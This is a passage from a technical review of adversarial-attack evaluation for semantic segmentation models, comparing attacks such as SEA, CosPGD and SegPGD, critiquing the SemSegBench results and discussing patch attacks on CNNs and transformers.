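At 4/255, where UPerNet holds up well, all six results are within about one point of each other. At 12/255, plain cross-entropy leaves more than twice as much mIoU as TsallisPGD does. The choice of loss therefore matters most when a model's accuracy is falling but has not yet collapsed, and comparisons between models are also most informative in that range.

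TsallisPGD had the best average rank for mIoU over 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget, at 1.57 against 2.57 for the runner-up, CosPGD. However, masked cross-entropy did slightly more damage to the PSPNet. Saving the image to an ordinary file would usually erase a perturbation as small as the one used on the PSPNet, so the PSPNet column shows the model's sensitivity rather than a practical attack.

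### Running several attacks

No single loss is the most effective in every case, so Croce and colleagues combine three in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA): masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a balanced version of the first that divides each pixel's contribution by the number of training pixels in its class. The balanced loss is designed to lower mIoU. SEA runs each attack for 300 steps and keeps the worst result for the model, using the greedy search described earlier when the score is mIoU.

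Croce and colleagues conjecture that the losses complement each other because flipped pixels behave differently at different budgets. In their explanation, a large budget pushes these pixels far from the decision boundary, where they are unlikely to revert, so an attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many stay close to the boundary, and the Jensen-Shannon loss has the advantage because it still gives them some weight. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation.

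SEA also varies the perturbation budget during the attack, because Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck whatever the loss and that a larger budget got them moving again. It runs the first 90 steps at twice the permitted budget, the next 90 at one and a half times, and the last 120 at the permitted budget. Each time the budget shrinks, SEA brings the perturbation back within the new limit. An optimiser called APGD adjusts the step size according to progress. For the same total number of steps, this schedule nearly always did more damage than a constant budget, with or without random restarts.

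A UPerNet without adversarial training had a clean mIoU of 77.2%. With a budget of only 0.5/255, its mIoU fell to 24.0% under CosPGD, 18.6% under SegPGD and 8.6% under SEA. Its retention ratio is therefore 0.31 under CosPGD but 0.11 under SEA.

Part of that gap has other causes. SEA takes 900 steps in all, while each of the other attacks took 300. Croce and colleagues also wrote their own version of CosPGD, which turned class scores into weights with a sigmoid function, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use a softmax. Agnihotri and colleagues tested both versions on the adversarially trained UPerNet, with APGD and 300 steps. At 12/255 the softmax version was the stronger attack, leaving an mIoU of 12.7% compared with 21.1% for the sigmoid version. CosPGD's weak result in the SEA comparison is therefore little evidence about the method as its inventors define it.

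The SEA ensemble is still stronger than the newest single attack, TsallisPGD. At 12/255, SEA left the adversarially trained UPerNet with 5.5%, and TsallisPGD left it with 9.7%. However, all three of SEA's attacks depend on gradients, so a model whose gradients are uninformative could look robust without being so. Croce and colleagues recommend adding strong attacks that need no gradients.

Many evaluations stop much earlier because of the computing time. Agnihotri and colleagues ran CosPGD on PASCAL VOC with a small CNN, and 3 steps took 27 minutes while 40 steps took 165 minutes. At that rate, 900 steps would take more than two days for one model and one perturbation budget.

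### One PSPNet under three attacks

Agnihotri and colleagues ran three attacks on an undefended PSPNet, again on PASCAL VOC, where its clean mIoU was 76.9%. The attacks used a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01.

| Steps | BIM | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.90% | 10.39% | 9.11% |
| 4 | 7.59% | 3.86% | 1.56% |
| 6 | 5.57% | 2.62% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 4.14% | 1.88% | 0.13% |

After ten steps, the model kept about 32 times as much mIoU under BIM as under CosPGD. This difference hardly matters for judging whether the model is safe, because even under BIM the model barely does better than labelling every pixel as background.

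This difference can seriously distort model rankings. Suppose one paper reports 18.9% for this PSPNet after two steps of BIM, and another reports 9% for a transformer after two steps of CosPGD. The PSPNet would appear twice as robust, even though it also scores 9% after two steps of CosPGD.

The robustness ranking of models can also change within a single study. Agnihotri and colleagues compared PSPNet with DeepLabV3, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. PSPNet looked more robust after three steps of SegPGD, but DeepLabV3 was ahead from five steps on. With CosPGD, DeepLabV3 was ahead after only three steps. PSPNet scored slightly higher on clean images (76.78% to 76.17%), so the better clean model also looked more robust under the weakest test, but not under the stronger ones. Two models with nearly equal clean scores can't settle the general question, but they show that a correlation between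 clean and robust mIoU may depend on how many steps the attack runs.

Stopping an attack early is even more misleading for models trained to resist attacks. On one such PSPNet, Agnihotri and colleagues measured 25.4% after ten steps of SegPGD at 8/255. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD for 300 steps at the same budget and measured 1.3%, and SEA reduced the score to zero.

The original robustness figures for that model had a different flaw. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the published attack code assumed pixel values between 0 and 1, but the actual values ran from 0 to 255. This mismatch can make an attack almost ineffective. If a budget of 8/255 is applied on the 0 to 255 scale, each value can change by at most about 0.03 of a brightness level.

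### The Mask2Former re-test

A weak attack distorts a comparison most when it is weak against only some of the models. For example, in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than the other models under PGD with the benchmark's standard settings (20 steps at ε = 8/255).

The benchmark did not use SegPGD or CosPGD to check this because running them would have required substantial changes to the code. Both attacks need a separate loss for every pixel, which Mask2Former's implementation doesn't supply because it works with whole masks. The researchers instead repeated PGD on ADE20K with a smaller budget of 2/255 and 40 steps. Mask2Former kept an mIoU of 0.35%, and SegFormer-B1 kept 3.8%. They concluded that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack.

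The re-test also shows that the first result understated Mask2Former's vulnerability. Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so if an attack can reduce the model's score to 0.35% at 2/255, its worst-case score at 8/255 on the same images can't be higher. A higher measured score would only mean that the attack had failed to find perturbations that lower the score that far.

The benchmark suggests that Mask2Former's masked attention produces sparse features, with many values at zero, and that this sparsity gives some inherent robustness. The re-test offers little support for this, since Mask2Former scored below SegFormer. The loss used in the attack may be a simpler explanation for the benchmark's result. Without a per-pixel loss, PGD has to increase some other quantity, presumably the model's own training loss, which also depends on how the predicted masks match the true ones.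 Increasing that loss may not change the final label map efficiently. If so, the benchmark's PGD attack on Mask2Former differed from its attack on SegFormer and was less suitable.

The reversal deserves some caution because both scores are close to zero, and the re-test changed the budget and the number of steps together, so it doesn't show which mattered. The figures for SegFormer-B1, 3.8% mIoU and 6.73% accuracy, are also identical to those that Agnihotri and colleagues published for the smaller SegFormer-B0 under the same budget and number of steps. One of the labels is probably wrong. That earlier experiment used a step size of 0.01, which is larger than the whole budget of 0.0078, and CosPGD reduced the same SegFormer to 1.68%, so the 3.8% was not a worst case either.

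In comparisons between CNNs and transformers, a design that obstructs one particular attack can appear to resist attacks in general. Giving every model the same number of attack steps doesn't solve this, because 20 steps may be enough to lower one model's score as far as it will go but far too few for another. A fair test adapts the attack to each architecture and continues until further steps stop lowering the score.

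### What an evaluation must report

Readers can judge a robustness figure only if they know the budget, the number of steps, the step size, the loss, the number of attacks and the image size.

An attack budget must specify a norm and a pixel scale as well as a number. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists an ℓ2 budget of 64 alongside its ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 64 permits a typical change of about 18/255 to every colour value in a 512 by 512 image. This would allow every change the ℓ∞ budget allows and more, yet the benchmark found the models slightly more robust under ℓ2. The number more likely means 64/255, since the benchmark's settings also write 8/255 as 8. The typical change would then be only about 0.07/255. The two readings differ by a factor of 255 and would lead to very different conclusions about the models' robustness.

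The number of attack steps is most useful when reported with evidence that it was enough. According to the benchmark, 20 steps are enough for comparing models. Croce and colleagues found that SEA grew substantially stronger between 50 and 300 steps on an adversarially trained model, while going from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. A curve of mIoU against steps shows whether mIoU has levelled off. Reporting the step size with the perturbation budget lets readers check whether the attack could reach the limit and whether a single step overshot it.

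A paper should describe the attack's loss exactly enough to distinguish a softmax from a sigmoid, and say whether it used the same loss against every model. If it combined several attacks, it should also give the rule for combining them. Random starting points matter less, since the standard deviation of the scores across three runs of SEA on one model was at most 0.4 points.

Image size affects both the clean and the attacked score. Matyasko and colleagues attacked central crops, which may be one reason why their PSPNet scored 68.6% on clean Cityscapes images while Kamann and Rother's scored 78.8%. A retention ratio from one of these studies doesn't apply directly to the other.

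Results at several budgets allow two further checks. If the score rises when the budget grows, the attack at the larger budget was too weak. At very large budgets, the score should fall to about zero. Croce and colleagues used this second check when their attacks got stuck. Accuracy eventually reached zero at larger budgets, so the gradients were still informative and the problem was the search itself.

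## Clean mIoU against robust mIoU across many models

PSPNet and DeepLabV3 swapped ranks in robust mIoU when the attack ran for a few more steps, but their clean mIoU differed by less than a point. A trend can only appear across many models with a wide spread of clean mIoU, and few researchers have attacked enough models to look for one. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the largest attempt, found no discernible relation under one perturbation budget and a strong relation under another.

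### Rank correlation

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks n models by clean mIoU and again by robust mIoU, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

This form assumes that no two models tie. Suppose two families of models, A and B, come in three sizes each, and rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Clean mIoU | Robust mIoU | Clean rank | Robust rank | d² |
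|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small | 70% | 12% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B small | 72% | 6% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A medium | 75% | 17% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B medium | 77% | 11% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A large | 80% | 22% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B large | 82% | 16% | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/210 = 0.49.

A coefficient like this is easier to judge as a success rate. Choosing the model with the higher clean mIoU also selects the more robust one in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of these models. For larger sets, the rate can be calculated from ρ if the two scores have a joint normal distribution.

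| Rank correlation | How often the better clean model of a random pair is also more robust |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

If the correlation between clean and robust mIoU is 0.5, choosing the model with the higher clean mIoU gives the less robust of two models one time in three, so clean mIoU is a poor substitute for running an attack. A correlation of about 0.9 is a reasonable minimum for relying on clean scores alone.

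Even that may overstate how well clean mIoU predicts robustness in practice, because engineers usually compare a shortlist of good models with similar clean scores, not random models. If the correlation is 0.8 over all models, and clean scores on the shortlist vary only 30% as much as in the full set, the correlation within the shortlist drops to about 0.37. The model with the higher clean score is then the more robust one in about 62% of pairs.

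### Early comparisons of convolutional networks

Arnab and colleagues describe earlier work on image classifiers in which Madry and colleagues varied the number of filters per layer and tested the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. Among networks trained only on clean images, those with the fewest parameters were the most vulnerable. If the same held for segmentation, the light models that fit into a car's computer would be a poor choice.

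In 2018, Arnab and colleagues compared eight CNN segmentation architectures on the 500 Cityscapes validation images and a reduced PASCAL VOC validation set of 346 images. Their main results come from two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the perturbation budget. The iterative attack moves each colour value by one brightness level per step and pushes every pixel's prediction towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 8/255 it runs for ten steps, which is few by later standards.

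On PASCAL VOC, the models built on ResNet were generally more accurate and more robust than those built on VGG, an older backbone of stacked convolutions. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed under the iterative attack because none of them did well. The ranking by retention ratio roughly matched the clean ranking, except at the top, where, as already described, DeepLab v2 retained more of its accuracy than the more accurate PSPNet.

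On Cityscapes, robustness depended little on model size. Attacks affected ENet (1.5 MB of parameters) and ICNet (30.1 MB) about as much as DilatedNet (512.6 MB). DilatedNet was more robust only under single-step attacks with budgets of at least 4/255, where the perturbation becomes visible. ENet, ICNet and ResNet all use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Arnab and colleagues concluded that these connections make a network more robust, but couldn't explain why. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections.

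DilatedNet provides a more direct test of whether accuracy brings robustness, because the full network differs from its simpler front end only by an added "context" module. The module raised clean accuracy but made the network slightly less robust at every budget on Cityscapes, under both attacks, and at most budgets on PASCAL VOC.

The order of the models also sometimes differed between datasets. Under FGSM with the largest budget, 32/255, PSPNet kept 27.9% of its IoU on PASCAL VOC and DilatedNet kept 12.2%. On Cityscapes, PSPNet kept 2.5% and DilatedNet 2.8%, a slight reversal, although both figures are too low for the difference to mean much.

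### Multiscale input and overconfident models

Much of DeepLab v2's lead came from multiscale input. The model processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights and uses the most confident prediction for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues attacked this version and three single-scale versions, all with a ResNet backbone and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. The figures are each version's IoU under attack as a share of its clean IoU, with the attack computed from that version's own gradients.

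| Input to DeepLab v2 | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 37.3% | 18.0% |
| 75% only | 39.7% | 17.9% |
| 100% only | 37.7% | 15.5% |
| All three | 53.1% | 21.5% |

A perturbation computed at one scale loses most of its effect at another. The iterative attack computed at half size did not lower the full-size version's IoU. An attacker who targets all three scales at once can partly overcome this protection. The multiscale version led the best single-scale version by 13 points under FGSM but by 3.5 points under the stronger attack.

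The ranking also depends on whether robustness is measured as the share of IoU a model keeps or as its absolute IoU under attack. Under what appears to be the same iterative attack, an FCN with a ResNet backbone kept 26.4% of its IoU, more than the multiscale DeepLab v2 did. Arnab and colleagues still recommended DeepLab v2 for safety-critical use, and its advantage over PSPNet was in absolute IoU.

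Another of their experiments shows how clean accuracy and robustness can be spuriously correlated. CRF-RNN is an FCN with an extra stage that encourages neighbouring and similar-looking pixels to take the same label. This stage improves clean accuracy, and CRF-RNN also held up markedly better than the plain FCN under untargeted attacks, which only try to make the labels wrong. The robustness came from the extra stage making predictions very confident, not from the smoothing itself. The average probability of the top class was 99.1%, against 95.2% for the plain FCN. A confident correct prediction has a tiny loss, so its gradient does little to guide the attack.

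Perturbations computed on the plain FCN damaged CRF-RNN more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself did. Attacks aimed at the least likely class removed nearly all of CRF-RNN's advantage. A component that raises accuracy and hides the gradient can therefore produce a correlation between clean and robust mIoU that disappears under a better attack.

### The design of SemSegBench

SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (May 2025), covers 76 checkpoints (trained models), including both CNNs and transformers. The researchers attacked each model with 20 steps each of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and used the lowest mIoU as the measure of its reliability. They did this under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and again under an ℓ2 budget that the paper gives as 64.

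A checkpoint trained on ADE20K can't be ranked with one trained on Cityscapes, so the 76 checkpoints have to be compared separately for each dataset. The paper lists 25 combinations of architecture and backbone for ADE20K, 26 for Cityscapes and 20 for PASCAL VOC. The other five checkpoints are probably Cityscapes models trained at a second image size. The main analysis uses the 25 ADE20K models, which fall into a few groups.

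| Architecture | Backbone | Type of backbone | Models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+, PSPNet | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 6 | All three |
| Mask2Former | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 2 | PGD only |
| Mask2Former | Swin, three sizes | Transformer | 3 | PGD only |
| SegFormer | MiT, six sizes | Transformer | 6 | All three |
| UPerNet | BEiT, two sizes | Transformer | 2 | All three |
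| UPerNet | InternImage, six sizes | Convolutional | 6 | All three |

When the researchers plotted these models by date, clean mIoU had risen over the years, but robust mIoU had not kept pace. This suggests that gains in clean accuracy do not bring equal gains in robustness.

### The floor effect at 8/255

Under the ℓ∞ budget, almost every model failed completely. The researchers concluded that this standard budget is too strong for analysing correlations on ADE20K, Cityscapes or PASCAL VOC. The attack creates a floor effect, pushing all the scores so close to zero that their order is uninformative.

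Agnihotri and colleagues measured how low mIoU can fall by attacking the smallest SegFormer on ADE20K with several budgets. After 20 attack steps, its mIoU at each budget was as follows.

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4.21% | 2.91% | 1.87% |
| 4/255 | 1.01% | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| 6/255 | 0.67% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 0.46% | 0.15% | 0.00% |

Even at a quarter of the standard budget, this model scores less than 2%. Two CNNs do no better at the standard budget. On PASCAL VOC, 20 steps of CosPGD at 8/255 reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 76.78% to 0.04% and DeepLabV3's from 76.17% to 0.12%. DeepLabV3's remaining mIoU is three times PSPNet's, but the difference is only 0.08 points. A 1.7-point change in the IoU of one of the 21 classes would produce it.

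Weaker attacks leave visible differences between models at 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same DeepLabV3 kept 6.84% and PSPNet 4.48%. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, models that did comparatively well under one attack also tended to do well under the others, except for CosPGD under the ℓ∞ budget. However, CosPGD can flip nearly all of the pixels that PGD leaves correct within the same budget, so ranking models by their PGD scores at this level would mostly reflect how poorly PGD searches for perturbations on each model.

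The absence of a correlation at 8/255 therefore doesn't show that clean accuracy and robustness are unrelated. But a high clean score alone gave no model in the benchmark useful protection at this budget. Ranking undefended models requires much smaller ℓ∞ budgets, probably well below 1/255. The PSPNet that Matyasko and colleagues attacked on Cityscapes had already dropped from 68.6% to about 5% at 0.25/255. One option is to measure the budget at which each model loses half of its clean mIoU, because this separates models that would all score near zero at 8/255.

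### How large the ℓ2 budget was

The benchmark's strong correlation between clean mIoU and robustness comes from the ℓ2 attacks, so the size of their budget matters. The benchmark cites the CosPGD paper for this budget, and Agnihotri and colleagues write their ℓ2 budgets there as 64/255 and 128/255, which supports reading the benchmark's 64 as 64/255. Two figure captions in the benchmark paper give the ℓ2 budget as 8/255, probably copied by mistake from the ℓ∞ captions.

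This perturbation is tiny in ℓ2 length. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every colour value of a 512 by 512 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length about 110 times as large. Within the ℓ2 budget, an attacker could change only 64 colour values by 8/255 each, since √64 · 8/255 = 64/255.

Published figures for DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC make it unlikely that the correlation is trivial, even with a budget this small. It would be trivial if the attack were so mild that the robust ranking mostly repeated the clean one. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, which had a clean mIoU of 76.17%, with the larger of their two ℓ2 budgets, 128/255, which is twice the benchmark's.

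| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.81% | 71.77% |
| PGD | 23.73% | 19.84% |
| SegPGD | 19.20% | 14.77% |
| CosPGD | 14.35% | 10.97% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method designed for classifiers, barely affected the model, but CosPGD cut the model's score to 19% of its clean value in 20 steps. A perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can evidently still do severe damage, because the attacker can concentrate it where the model is most sensitive.

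The attack does less damage at 64/255, and Agnihotri and colleagues published those results only as curves. An attack with twice that budget removes four fifths of a model's accuracy, so the smaller one is unlikely to be harmless. The benchmark's ℓ2 test probably falls in the useful range where an attack lowers accuracy without eliminating it, at least for CNNs like this DeepLabV3.

If so, a strong correlation would be informative, because retention ratios could differ between models, and clean mIoU could predict the ranking only if those differences were small or favoured the more accurate models. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* offers some support for the second possibility, since SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones withstood the ℓ2 attacks somewhat.

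The table also shows that 20 steps were not enough for this model. Between 20 and 100 steps, CosPGD lowered mIoU by another 3.4 points, nearly a quarter of the mIoU left after 20 steps. Stopping at 20 steps preserves the ranking only if further steps would affect all the models about equally.

### How strong the ℓ2 correlation is

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* shows the relation in scatter plots and describes it in words, but gives no correlation coefficient. The descriptions are not always consistent. The paper calls the link between ℓ2 robustness and robustness to image corruptions "positive, but not strong" in one place and includes it among strong positive correlations in another. Without a coefficient, "strong" could mean 0.6 or 0.95, which would lead an engineer to quite different decisions. The researchers released their evaluations, so others can calculate the coefficients.

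Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. For 25 independent models and a measured rank correlation of 0.8, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.91. That range includes both values that would make clean mIoU a rough guide to robust mIoU and values above the 0.9 threshold.

The 25 models are also far from independent, since twelve of them are SegFormers and InternImages in six sizes each. Larger versions usually have higher clean mIoU, and the benchmark suggests that they also resist the ℓ2 attacks better. These two size trends would make a scatter plot look convincing even if clean mIoU were no help in choosing between families. In the example with families A and B, clean mIoU ranks the three sizes within each family perfectly, but the model with the highest clean mIoU gets 16% under attack, while the most robust model gets 22%. Calculating the correlation separately within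 and between families would show whether clean mIoU predicts robustness across families or only across sizes.

Mask2Former's scores are also biased, because they come from PGD alone, while the other models get the worst of three attacks. On DeepLabV3 at 128/255, using PGD alone would have given a score of 23.73% instead of 14.35%. A similar difference would raise the scores of the Mask2Former models, which make up five of the 25 in the plot. If these models also rank high on clean images, which is likely given their newer design and Swin backbones, the inflated scores would strengthen the correlation without reflecting real robustness. Mask2Former fell below a SegFormer in the re-test at a smaller ℓ∞ budget, which gives some support to this possibility.

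The most useful reanalysis would leave out Mask2Former, use the retention ratio as well as robust mIoU, and treat each model family as one group. Until someone publishes it, the ℓ2 result is best read as evidence that more accurate undefended models tend to lose less to very small perturbations, though we don't know how strong that tendency is.

### Cityscapes and the agreement between datasets

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, CosPGD at 8/255 reduced almost every model's mIoU to nearly zero, as it did on ADE20K. The models ranked in similar orders under the other attacks, so the Cityscapes scores under ℓ2 attacks contain more than random noise.

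*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also compares the models across datasets. Each model was trained and tested once on ADE20K and once on Cityscapes, and the list of models contains 22 such pairs. The clean scores on the two datasets agreed closely, with no outliers. The scores under the ℓ2 attacks correlated only weakly between the datasets, and those under the ℓ∞ attacks were too close to zero to compare.

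These findings are hard to reconcile with a strong link between clean mIoU and ℓ2 robustness on both datasets. Suppose the clean rankings correlate at 0.95, and clean mIoU correlates with ℓ2 robustness at 0.9 on each dataset. If the other influences on robustness are unrelated between the datasets, the two robustness rankings should correlate at about

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77

Any influence common to both, such as an architectural feature that helps everywhere, would normally raise the figure. A correlation of 0.77 is not weak. If the observed value were 0.3 and the link on ADE20K really were 0.9, the same calculation would put the link on Cityscapes at about 0.35.

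These numbers are illustrative because the paper reports none, and a few unusual models can shift a correlation among 22 pairs. But they suggest that the strong ADE20K result doesn't fully carry over to Cityscapes. An engineer ranking street-scene models by robustness shouldn't rely on ADE20K attack results, and has even less reason to rely on ADE20K clean mIoU.

Training could explain part of the disagreement, since two checkpoints with the same architecture can differ in training schedule and image size from one dataset to the other. Arnab and colleagues had earlier found that single-step attacks did far more damage on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC. They suspected that the lower variety of scenes in Cityscapes might make networks learn more vulnerable weights.

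### CNNs, transformers and model size

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that transformers had slightly higher clean mIoU than CNNs and were significantly more robust to image corruptions. It makes no such claim about adversarial attacks on segmentation models.

The division into types is also questionable. The paper's text cites InternImage as an example of a vision transformer backbone. Its inventors built it on deformable convolutions, as the title of their own paper says. A deformable convolution still takes a weighted sum under a filter, but the network shifts the positions where the filter reads the image:

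y(p) = Σₖ wₖ · x(p + pₖ + Δpₖ)

Here p is the output position, pₖ is a fixed position in the filter and Δpₖ is an offset that the network computes from the input. Ordinary convolution has Δpₖ = 0. InternImage resembles transformers in that its filters can adapt to the image and reach distant positions, but it has no self-attention between all pairs of patches.

Whether InternImage counts as a transformer or a CNN affects a large part of the comparison. The ADE20K results cover 17 transformers and 8 CNNs if it counts as a transformer, but 11 and 14 if it counts as a CNN. The researchers single out InternImage for combining good clean accuracy with robustness to corruptions, and they describe only InternImage and SegFormer as somewhat robust to ℓ2 attacks. Since InternImage is convolutional and SegFormer is a transformer, the ℓ2 observation gives little reason to credit self-attention.

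The age of the design may matter more than whether it is a CNN or a transformer. Most of the other CNNs in the benchmark use ResNets, which are several years older than the transformers. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, 2023) separated the two factors better by including ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional backbone, alongside the transformers SETR, SegFormer and Segmenter. It tested domain shift rather than adversarial attacks, applying models trained on Cityscapes to other street scenes. The recent CNNs and transformers were both much more robust than the ResNet baselines. If the comparison had included only ResNets and transformers, the whole gain would have seemed to come from using transformers. The same mistake is possible with adversarial attacks, though this result can't show how large it would be.

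Model size doesn't reliably predict robustness either. In the benchmark, parameter count correlated moderately with clean mIoU but more weakly with robustness. The researchers conclude that architecture matters more than size, and their main example is that Mask2Former scored higher than InternImage under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks with far fewer parameters. That comparison is weak evidence, because InternImage was tested with SegPGD and CosPGD and Mask2Former was not. The ENet and DilatedNet results on Cityscapes support the conclusion better, since both networks were tested with the same attacks, although those attacks were weak.

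### Changing only the backbone

The difference between convolution and self-attention is easier to isolate when both kinds of backbone feed the same decoder. SemSegBench contains two such comparisons on ADE20K, and both have limitations. It tests Mask2Former with ResNet and Swin backbones, but only against PGD, an attack that may not suit Mask2Former. It tests UPerNet with the transformer BEiT and the convolutional InternImage against all three attacks. But BEiT has its own pretraining method, learning to fill in hidden parts of images, and this could account for a difference between the two. The benchmark has no BEiT models for Cityscapes, which leaves only the Mask2Former comparison.

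Mask2Former had higher clean accuracy with the transformer backbones than with the ResNets, but its PGD scores can't show whether its robustness was also higher.

Older results show that robustness can differ considerably between two CNN backbones. Arnab and colleagues found that an FCN kept 15.2% of its clean IoU with VGG-16 and 26.4% with ResNet-101, apparently under the iterative attack at 8/255. DeepLab v2 also did better with ResNet. A gap of this size between a CNN and a transformer would therefore not show that self-attention caused it.

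The best-matched pairs come from object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, includes six detectors that each come with both a ConvNeXt and a Swin backbone of the same nominal size. Under BIM and PGD attacks at 8/255, CNN and transformer backbones were comparably robust across all the detectors in the benchmark, with a marginal advantage for transformers. The detector TOOD was an exception, since its robustness was relatively high with Swin but among the lowest in the benchmark with ConvNeXt.

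Replacing the backbone in the TOOD detector can change its robustness a great deal, but the overall results give little sign that either backbone type has a general advantage. The effect may depend on how the backbone interacts with the rest of the detector. The researchers found no overall correlation between clean accuracy and attack robustness in detection, but they reported a strong one in segmentation under ℓ2 attacks. The two tasks use different losses and scores, but the detection tests also used only the ℓ∞ budget, so the contrast may come from the budget as much as from the task.

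For Cityscapes, a comparable test would combine one decoder, such as UPerNet, with ConvNeXt and Swin backbones of similar size, pretrained on the same images. Training each model several times would show how much robustness varies by chance. The perturbation budgets would have to start well below 1/255, and the attacks would have to run until the scores level off. If the two kinds of backbone then differed in robustness at equal clean mIoU, architecture would be a credible explanation.

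## Attacks confined to one region of a street scene

Attacks on the whole image gave little evidence of a general difference between transformers and CNNs. The difference is clearer when the attacker can change only one part of the image, such as a roadside poster. In a comparison of 14 Cityscapes models, altering a small square in the middle of the image made the SegFormers lose most of their accuracy on the rest of it. Some CNNs with almost the same clean accuracy lost much less.

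### How a local change reaches distant labels

To find out which pixels in a receptive field really matter, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure the influence of an input pixel x on an output y by the derivative ∂y/∂x. They call the region where this influence isn't negligible the effective receptive field. In a CNN, a pixel near the centre of the field can affect the output along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. For n layers of equally weighted k-by-k filters, the influence roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, in pixels, of

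σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With 50 layers of three-by-three filters, the theoretical receptive field reaches 50 pixels in every direction, but σ is only 5.8 pixels. Doubling the depth doubles the theoretical reach but raises σ only to 8.2 pixels. In real networks, lower resolution in the deeper layers and dilated filters widen the effective field, while residual connections narrow it.

An attack from outside a pixel's effective receptive field may still affect its prediction, because the field is measured with derivatives, which describe small changes to typical inputs, while an attacker searches for unusual inputs. Some CNNs, such as PSPNet and DeepLabV3, also average features over the whole image. A region that covers 2% of the feature map always has 2% of the weight in that average, but an attacker can still shift the average by making the region's values extreme.

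In attention, the weight itself depends on the content. Suppose a query compares itself with N keys, and one key's matching score exceeds all the others, which are tied, by s. The weight of that key is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + N − 1)

SegFormer's last stage has 1,024 keys for a 1024 by 1024 crop. At s = 0 each key has a weight of 0.1%, while at s = 7 the favoured key has 52%. An attacker who controls the pixels behind one key can try to create such an advantage for many queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on DETR, an object-detection transformer. The patch moved one key towards the cluster of queries, so all queries attended to it and DETR failed to detect the remaining objects.

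Context modules in CNNs also let an attack change predictions far from the pixels it alters. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann changed only static parts of Cityscapes scenes, such as road and buildings, at least d pixels from any moving object. They tried to make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background class. The images measured 512 by 1024 pixels. The last three columns show how much of the targeted area the network labeled as the attacker intended under an ℓ∞ attack.

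| Network | Source of wider context | Clean mIoU | d = 0 | d = 100 | d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | None added | 66% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolution | 64% | 86% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 67% | 90% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Averages over regions | 73% | 90% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 72% | 90% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped once it had succeeded on 90% of the target, so the first column of results understates the damage to the last three networks.

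Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to such attacks. At a distance of 100 pixels, the rank correlation between clean mIoU and the share of relabelled pixels is 0.8. But with only five networks, one in 15 random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. DRN is also less accurate than FCN but more vulnerable, which suggests that a network's use of context matters more than its accuracy.

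### Separating attention from the backbone

Since CNNs can contain attention and a transformer-like network can do without it, researchers can test the effects of attention and architecture separately. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed a patch of 150 by 150 pixels in the lower right corner of ADE20K images. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model output a false label map that replaced every true class with a class absent from the image. The score is the mIoU between the model's output and this false map, so a higher score means a more vulnerable model.

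| Decoder and backbone | How distant positions interact | Match with the false map |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | Convolution | 5.9% |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | Convolution | 7.0% |
| FPN, PoolFormer | Pooling in place of attention | 9.6% |
| UPerNet, Swin | Attention within windows | 20.8% |
| Non-local, ResNet-50 | Convolution, then global attention | 40.4% |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global attention | 74.6% |
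| UPerNet, DeiT | Global attention | 79.2% |

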